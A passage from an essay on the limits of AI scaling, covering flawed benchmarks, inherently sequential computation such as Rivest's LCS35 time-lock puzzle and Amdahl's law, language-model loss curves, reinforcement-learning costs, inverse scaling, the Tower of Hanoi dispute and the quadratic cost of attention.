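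Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the essay on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to show progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59 per cent. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a bad test does not show that an ability is missing, and that models have kept improving on tests designed to prevent memorisation, though their gains on these have been smaller.

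Landgrebe and Smith's essay, dated 9 October 2026, makes a testable prediction that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. A week later, AI systems at two companies disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, using arguments that no training data could have contained. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore the kind of system they expect computers to handle. That would protect their claim about dialogue and everyday life, but the prediction as they worded it makes no exception for mathematics.

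## Computations that more processors cannot speed up

A computation can be slow even when the total amount of work is modest, if each step depends on the result of the previous one. It does not scale in the data-centre engineer's sense, because it takes as long on a thousand machines as on one. This could matter for AI, since developers have made much of their progress by running enormous numbers of processors in parallel.

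### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule for its 35th anniversary, planning to open it 35 years later. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, supplied a puzzle called LCS35 to act as the lock. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n, and repeats these steps on the result, for a total of about 80 trillion squarings. With n = 253, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236. The fourth term is 3 because 16 × 16 is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 253. In the real puzzle, n has about 2,048 binary digits.

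A second computer cannot speed up a chain of squarings, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed using puzzles built on such chains to keep a message unreadable until some future time. They rejected the simpler idea of encrypting the message with a short key that the recipient finds by trial and error, because many computers can share that search.

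Whoever sets the puzzle has a shortcut. Rivest made n by multiplying two secret primes. In the small example, 253 is 11 × 23, and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 powers. Ten squarings produce 2^1,024, which has the same remainder as 2^144, because 1,024 is 4 × 220 + 144. In the real puzzle, this trick replaces 80 trillion squarings with about 2,100. Anyone who could factor n could use it too, but Rivest and colleagues expected factoring to take longer than the squarings if the primes were large enough. They knew of no obvious way to share the work among many machines, but they did not prove that there is no other shortcut.

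To make the puzzle last 35 years, Rivest had to forecast the speed of single computers. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he recalled estimating 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. He assumed this would rise by 22 per cent a year until 2012 and by 7.5 per cent a year after that.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. The computation took three years and three months on an ordinary PC, according to Rivest (2019), *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. An international group finished on 10 May after two months, using a new squaring method on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure for one task. Åberg (2019), *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, quotes Fabrot's count of 79,685,186,856,218 squarings and a report that the FPGA took 70 nanoseconds for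 each. The rates and times in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Hardware | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Computer of 1999 | 3,000 | about 840 years |
| Fabrot's PC | about 780,000 | 3 years and 3 months |
| One FPGA | about 14 million | about 65 days |
| A thousand FPGAs | about 14 million | about 65 days |

Rivest's forecast implied about 66,000 squarings a second by 2019, so Fabrot's PC was more than ten times as fast as he had expected. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest commented that the need for 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that each one took much less time than he had predicted.

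The puzzle takes roughly 10^17 elementary multiplications. The processors that trained GPT-6 Astra could do them in a few milliseconds if the work could be divided among them.

Rivest's replacement puzzle requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as the original, and its n is 3,072 binary digits long, according to ScienceBlogs' *ron rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). At 70 nanoseconds per squaring, the puzzle would take 160 years to solve. MIT expects it to last at least 15 years, so it is again allowing for much faster chips.

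### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Most tasks mix steps that have to wait with steps that can run side by side. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much the waiting matters. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, of which five hours of work must happen in order and the other 95 divide evenly among any number of processors. With N processors, the job takes 5 + 95/N hours. More generally, if a share s of the work is sequential, N processors finish the job faster than one by a factor of

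1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/s. If 5 per cent of the work is sequential, the limit is 20. Ten processors give a speed-up of 6.9, a hundred give 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6, so adding more would help very little.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem. A weather service with more processors can produce a more detailed forecast in the same time. Suppose the five sequential hours stay the same, but 100 processors spend the other 95 hours on 100 times as much parallel work. They finish in 100 hours what would take one processor 5 + 9,500 = 9,505 hours, a speed-up of about 95.

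The two results are consistent, because the sequential part is only 0.05 per cent of the larger job, and Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 95 for that share. But Gustafson's reply fails if the sequential part grows with the problem, and it doesn't help someone who wants the original answer sooner. For example, a thousand FPGAs could solve a thousand time-lock puzzles in 65 days, but they couldn't solve a single puzzle in an hour.

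### Is anything inherently sequential?

Amdahl's law applies to a given algorithm, and another algorithm for the same problem may have a smaller sequential part. Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 steps. But half a million processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

Theorists put problems like this in a class called NC. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines it as the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. NC is part of P, since a single processor can do the work of all the processors in turn. Most theorists believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it.

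The standard candidate is the circuit value problem. The input is a list of logic gates together with the values fed into them, and the question is whether the last gate outputs 1. Here is a small circuit with x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1:

- g1 = x or y
- g2 = g1 and z
- g3 = not g2
- g4 = g3 or y

Working down the list gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the answer is no. One processor can do this quickly even for a million gates. But it is hard to see how a thousand processors could do it much faster, because a gate may depend on any of the gates before it.

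In 1975 Richard Ladner showed that the circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that a fast parallel algorithm for it would give one for every problem in P. This is because one can write out any computation as a circuit. In the table of steps and memory cells from the chess proof, a few gates can compute each cell from the row before, so a program that runs in polynomial time becomes a circuit of polynomial size. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) notes that a restricted version of the problem stays P-complete even when the input lists the gates in a workable order, so finding that order is not what makes the problem difficult.

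More processors can speed up some circuits even when the gates form a long chain. If each gate passes a single bit to the next, it can do only four things with that bit: keep it, flip it, replace it with 0 or replace it with 1. Any two neighbouring gates combine into one gate of the same kind, so processors can merge a million gates in 20 rounds, just as they add a million numbers. If each stage passes on 100 bits, this method fails in general, because a table of what two stages do together could need 2^100 entries.

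The usual description of P-complete problems as "inherently sequential" is accurate only if P ≠ NC. There is even less theoretical support for calling the time-lock puzzle sequential, because nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete. Still, a proof that P = NC might not help anyone open a time capsule early, because NC allows any polynomial number of processors, and a method that needed the square of 80 trillion processors would be useless.

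No 2026 result in complexity theory settles whether P = NC, but one shows that a well-known problem is in NC. The problem is to test whether n workers can each be given a different one of n jobs, given a list of who can do what. Earlier parallel algorithms for this either made random choices or needed slightly more than a polynomial number of processors. *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, by Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, gives an algorithm that does neither. According to Computational Complexity in July, the test uses determinants, which have fast parallel algorithms even though the usual way to compute them, Gaussian elimination, looks sequential. Failing to find a parallel method for a problem is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

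Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication contains a proof that a circuit for detecting duplicates in a list of n items needs at least n × (log n)^a gates, for some a above zero. No earlier bound for general circuits on comparable problems grew faster than n. The new bound is on the number of gates, whereas P ≠ NC concerns depth, the length of the longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before.

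### Fixed layers and written reasoning

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel, but it can't start until the previous layer finishes. A model with 100 layers therefore does about 100 sequential stages of work for each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

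Written reasoning adds stages. Each token the model writes depends on the ones before it, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning give a 100-layer model about 100,000 sequential stages. The model could evaluate a long circuit by writing down the value of one gate at a time, if it doesn't make too many errors.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important tasks will require more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. The paper compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but a solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, while each square in a hard puzzle depends on others.

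Liu and colleagues expect physical simulation, planning and answering mathematical questions to be hard to parallelize too. Colliding billiard balls, for example, can act as logic gates, so predicting where they end up is in general as hard to parallelize as the circuit value problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer without written reasoning is "provably incapable" of solving the general versions of such problems, but the proof depends on their assumption that some problems in P cannot be parallelized efficiently.

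Liu and colleagues take their experimental evidence from other groups. On four sets of mathematics problems, models did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote over several shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. On PhD-level science questions, voting eventually stopped helping, whereas longer reasoning kept improving the score until it reached the model's length limit. In a simulated task with a humanoid robot, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although it had only about a hundredth as many weights. Liu and colleagues also cite the gains that Hex programs make from more search, but more search also increases the total computation, so these gains don't separate the effect of sequential work from that of parallel work.

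Majority voting is also a poor way to use parallel attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, the wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote. But if a computer can check the answers, one correct attempt is enough, and ten independent attempts have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one.

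A system can also take many steps without being able to solve problems that require many steps in sequence. Diffusion models, which produce most AI-generated images, start with random noise and gradually remove it. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a model cannot solve any problem that a fixed number of layers could not, even if it takes infinitely many steps. The steps converge on an answer that far fewer steps would approximate. In image-generation experiments, quality stopped improving after about 300 steps.

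Like the theorem about chess, the theory behind the hypothesis is about the worst case as problems grow. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or approximate the answer well enough. A school mathematics problem that takes five steps does not need a network of unlimited depth.

### How fast a model can train

Training is sequential too, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Developers can use more processors by putting more examples in each batch, which makes the gradient more accurate. But once the gradient is accurate enough, further examples hardly change the step.

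In 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the number of training steps needed is roughly S × (1 + C/B), where B is the batch size, S is the number of steps needed however large the batch is, and C is a batch size that depends on the task. If B equals C, training takes 2S steps. Making the batch ten times as large reduces this to 1.1S, but the model then processes 5.5 times as many examples in total. As in Amdahl's law, adding processors cannot reduce the time below a minimum.

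The processors also have to exchange results during each step. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each step runs forwards and then backwards through them, and each pass through a layer needs 20 microseconds of communication. Each step then takes at least 4 milliseconds, and a million steps take at least about 67 minutes. Training GPT-6 Astra took months, so this minimum is far from the main constraint. But as developers divide the same work among more processors, each processor spends a larger share of its time waiting for results.

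Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that, for three-month training runs, moving data would begin to waste much of the hardware's capacity above about 10^28 calculations, and that runs above about 10^31 would be infeasible. The first figure is only about ten times the size of the Astra run. They noted that larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, might allow much larger runs. But if the serial scaling hypothesis is right, a model with fewer layers could be worse at some tasks unless it compensated with more written reasoning.

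### Ten thousand agents

If difficult thinking were mostly sequential, a large team of AI agents should finish barely sooner than one agent. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent. No chain of dependent steps can have taken longer than 88 hours, so if all the work was necessary, at most one part in 10,000 was sequential.

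Much of the agents' work was probably unnecessary. Agents working on an open problem try many approaches, most of which fail. This work divides well among machines, like a search for a key. A single agent that happened to choose the right approach at the start might have needed only a few days. The other agents would then have made it more likely that at least one agent chose the right approach, without reducing the time that approach took.

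OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October is a clearer case of Gustafson's reply. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that one model tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. The problems were largely separate, so more processors meant more solutions in the same time. Failed attempts also did little harm, because a computer can check a proof.

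### Speed and ability

A sequential bottleneck limits how soon a machine can reach an answer, but not whether it can. One processor can do any of these computations if it has enough time, as Fabrot's PC did. People also have to think in sequence, and their neurons are much slower than computer chips. The bottleneck is therefore a poor argument against AGI, though it may limit how much faster than people an AGI could think.

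Speed can still limit what a machine achieves. A self-driving car that makes the right decision too late can still crash. Speed also limits forecasts that AI will compress decades of research into a few months. If 5 per cent of the time in a research programme goes on experiments that cannot be sped up or run in parallel, a century of research would still take five years, even if AI did everything else instantly.

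## Language models: diminishing returns, reversals and long tasks

Extra computation is worth paying for only if it improves the results, however many processors a developer can use at once. No theorem establishes whether more computation improves language models, so the evidence comes from measurements.

### The price of a lower loss

A language model's loss is its average penalty for predicting the next token. Developers usually calculate the penalty as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, which would be one bit if the logarithm were base 2.

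In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of text and the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that also allows for a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The symbols have these meanings:

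- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody could predict text perfectly. The estimate was 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. More computation can reduce only the last two terms, which add up to 0.246.

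Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations. If a developer divides a growing budget between parameters and text in the best way, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to the computation raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or −0.154. Halving that part takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times as much computation, and halving it again takes about 8,000 times the original amount. For Chinchilla, the first halving would lower the total loss only from 1.94 to 1.81. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, each halving would take just under three years.

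These numbers are sensitive to the exponents. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data from the 2022 paper and got exponents that reduce the 90 to about 50. Developers have also since found training methods that lower the loss without more computation.

### The loss curve of 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens on average, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing between 2.1. The improvement looks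 small for such a large difference in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has begun to fall faster, whereas the power law predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly if computation grows at a steady rate and methods stay the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

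Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take more than three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old rate and less than six months at the new one, so the timing depends on whether the new rate lasts. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI's help with the research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw offers a more mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then got the benefits of two years of ordinary research all at once. If gw is right, part of the steep fall was catching up and will not be repeated. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it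 but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

Anthropic published its own curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

The size of the improvement also depends on the floor, which nobody knows. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37 per cent of the reducible loss. If it is 0.7, the same fall removed 71 per cent.

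Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable, because it measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with a capability index that combines many tests. The table shows this comparison for four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

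| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model and had the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 scored higher because reinforcement learning had taught them to reason at length before answering. METR found no break in the capability indexes corresponding to the one in OpenAI's loss. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving this can raise test scores with little change in loss.

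### What longer reasoning costs

Reasoning models can use more computation either through more reinforcement learning or by writing more before they answer. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the two using OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, letting a model reason for about 100 times as long raised its score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. The same improvement took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

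Increasing reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because developers had spent so little on it. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. But if reinforcement learning already costs 100 units, ten times as much raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. No company could afford that increase once reinforcement learning made up a large share of its budget. Longer reasoning needs a smaller increase, but it adds to the cost of every answer.

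Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers might be losing the ability to turn computation into intelligence. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that the methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Ord had also assumed that progress in pretraining had stalled, but a few months later OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. His arithmetic still usefully describes what happens when a developer spends more without changing its methods.

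Other ways of using more computation per answer show similar returns. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites a study in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The survey found no general law, because the results depend on the method, the difficulty of the question and the accuracy of the feedback.

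Long reasoning also helps more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Scores on the fourth, WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate throughout. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

### When more computation makes answers worse

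Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because a model that is better at predicting human writing is also better at predicting the misconceptions in it.

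A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One of them asks whether a person was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $5 is a bad one, even for someone who wins. Up to GPT-3.5, larger OpenAI models were more likely to judge the bet by how it turned out. GPT-4 got every question right. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google repeated all 11 tasks with a 540-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy still fell with size on only four. On six, it fell at first and then rose.

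Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models very easy questions with irrelevant material in the middle. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with up to five sentences about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. They used 2,500 questions of this kind and another 2,500 with Python code as the irrelevant material.

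In one version of the experiment, the researchers set how long the models should reason. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. With Python code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less, and on the Python questions it improved with longer reasoning.

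In another version, the researchers set no reasoning length. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70 per cent of its shortest answers and 30 per cent of its longest. This larger drop is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because something else could cause both the mistakes and the longer answers. The experiment with set lengths avoids most of this problem, and R1 showed no such drop in it.

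The models also did worse with longer reasoning when they had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. They started with sensible guesses but came to rely on plausible but irrelevant factors, which a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected. Longer reasoning did little or no harm on standard arithmetic tests or the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and o3 and Opus 4 reacted very differently to the same questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to models of late 2026.

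Like game-tree pathology, the reversals are real but occur only under particular conditions. Nobody has shown that they get worse without limit as models grow, and several disappeared in larger or newer models.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many sceptics took as proof that reasoning models do not scale to hard problems. Its best-known test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that starts with n disks stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

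In the Tower of Hanoi, the n − 1 smaller disks must all be on the spare peg before the largest disk can move, and then they must move again to go on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. This is an unconditional lower bound, so no algorithm can solve the puzzle in fewer moves. But each move is easy to work out, and a program of a few lines can print all of them.

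The Apple team asked models to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 did well with few disks, but by ten disks they failed every time. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Near the size at which they failed, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions, Claude made its first mistake after only a few moves.

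Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude as a co-author. Lawsen objected that the full list of moves might not fit within the models' output limits. At about ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution takes around 10,000 tokens, which is within Claude's limit of 64,000, while a 13-disk solution would take about 82,000. The limit therefore explains failures on puzzles with 13 or more disks, which a fair test would leave out, but it doesn't explain failures on ten-disk puzzles.

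Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones. (Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.)

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025. When they limited the River Crossing puzzles to solvable ones, models easily solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when allowed to work in stages.

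So the models of 2025 could write a program for the method, but they could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps by hand. Few people could either, though most would notice a wrong move sooner. If a system can run its own programs, this failure matters little on a puzzle with a known algorithm, but it matters more in work that nobody can reduce to a short program.

### How small errors compound

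If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and irreversible, it completes n steps without error with probability p^n. The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Accuracy per move | 7 disks (127 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 0.003% | 10^-4,577 |
| 99.9% | 88% | 36% | 10^-456 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 3 × 10^-46 |
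| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 35% |

A collapse between seven and ten disks therefore does not require a sudden loss of reasoning ability. A model with a steady accuracy of 99.5 per cent per move would solve seven disks about half the time and ten disks about once in 170 attempts. (A steady error rate does not explain why the models began to reason less.)

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in talks in 2023 to argue that models which write one token after another are doomed, because the chance that an answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. People finish long jobs despite making many mistakes, because they check their work.

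In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas reported that a language model system with error checks had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write long reasoning and got about 0.2 per cent of single moves wrong. At that error rate, its chance of finishing without checks would have been about 10^-912.

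The system split the job into single moves. For each move, it gave a fresh copy of the model the current position, the previous move and the rule to follow. It collected answers until one led the others by three votes. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong.

If each vote is right with probability p and the wrong votes all agree, the probability that the wrong answer is the first to lead by k votes is 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k). The next table uses p = 0.998.

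| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run with 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 500 | about 10^-912 |
| 2 votes | about 1 in 250,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes only about three times as many model calls as asking once, because nearly all the votes agree. The lead needed to make success nearly certain grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a run of n moves takes about n log n calls in total. With one call per move, the chance of success would shrink exponentially as n grows.

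However, as with any majority vote, if the model usually makes the same mistake at some position, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the rule and the division into steps, so the run tested only whether the system could carry out a plan it was given.

Mistakes within one long text are often not independent. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models became more likely to make a mistake when the text already contained their own mistakes, so long runs fail more often than p^n implies. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it. In a simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps.

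The formula also shows why small gains in accuracy per step can matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693, and at 99.99 per cent, 6,931. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, but each makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

METR similarly records how long software tasks take people and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the estimates: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was about 6 hours, or about 90 times that for GPT-4, although the two models had much the same loss by Mowshowitz's reading of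 OpenAI's data.

The most recent of these figures is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR also uses tasks that a program can mark, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the models look better than they are. Naam writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research, and that the lengths at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. One would expect this if success on long tasks depends on catching mistakes, since real work often gives no clear sign that something has gone wrong.

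### The cost of long texts

A long task also produces a long text, and transformers need more computation per token as the text grows because of attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query with that token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the values.

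Attention computes a score between each token and itself, and between each token and every earlier one, so n tokens require n(n + 1)/2 scores. Each of the many attention units in every layer computes 500,500 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of one million. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples this work. This hardly matters for short texts, because the rest of the layer takes more computation. GPT-3, which represents each token by 12,288 numbers, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Its attention would take as much computation as the rest of the layer only when about 74,000 tokens came before the current one.

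Theorists have tried to prove that attention needs about n^2 steps. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that an algorithm can approximate attention in little more than n steps if the numbers in the queries and keys are small enough. They also proved that no algorithm can do it in n^1.99 steps if the numbers are somewhat larger, but this proof assumes the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false.

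Their proof uses another problem, called orthogonal vectors. Given two collections, each containing n lists of zeros and ones, the task is to determine whether some list from the first and some list from the second never have a 1 in the same place. Checking every pair takes about n^2 comparisons, and under the orthogonal-vectors conjecture, no algorithm does much better.

Fast attention would refute the conjecture. If one collection supplies the queries and the other supplies the keys, the numbers can be chosen so that a pair's weight shrinks by a factor of e^20 for every place where both lists have a 1. With a million keys, the pairs that share a 1 then add up to a weight of at most about 0.002 for each query, whereas a single pair with no shared 1 has a weight of 1. Even a rough approximation of the total would therefore show whether such a pair exists.

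In 2005, Ryan Williams showed how to turn satisfiability into an orthogonal vectors problem by splitting a formula's variables into two halves. Each assignment to one half becomes a list with an entry for every clause, 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their lists never have a 1 in the same place. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore speed up satisfiability, but a fast algorithm for satisfiability does not give one for orthogonal vectors. So the disproof removed a reason to believe the conjecture but did not refute it.

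The remaining support for the conjecture depends on how long the lists are. A fast algorithm for fairly long lists would also beat 2^n on formulas with clauses of any length, and whether that is possible is still open. Alman and Song's theorem concerns lists of only about log n entries, where satisfiability no longer supports the conjecture. Their lower bound still follows from the conjecture, but anyone who uses it now has to assume the conjecture for short lists directly.

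This matters little to engineers, because an improvement as small as October's for 3SUM would save about 1 per cent of the attention work on a text of a million tokens. Larger savings come from computing something slightly different. Some models restrict most layers to nearby tokens. Others replace attention with a fixed-size summary that they update after each token, so the work grows in proportion to n. A fixed-size summary cannot reproduce an arbitrarily long text exactly, so these models sometimes lose a detail that matters later.

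AI agents on long jobs often make a similar trade by writing notes and continuing from those instead of the full text. Ten texts of 100,000 tokens need a tenth as many attention scores as one text of a million tokens, but the agent can no longer see anything it left out of its notes.

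## The human brain, and whether larger minds would cost too much

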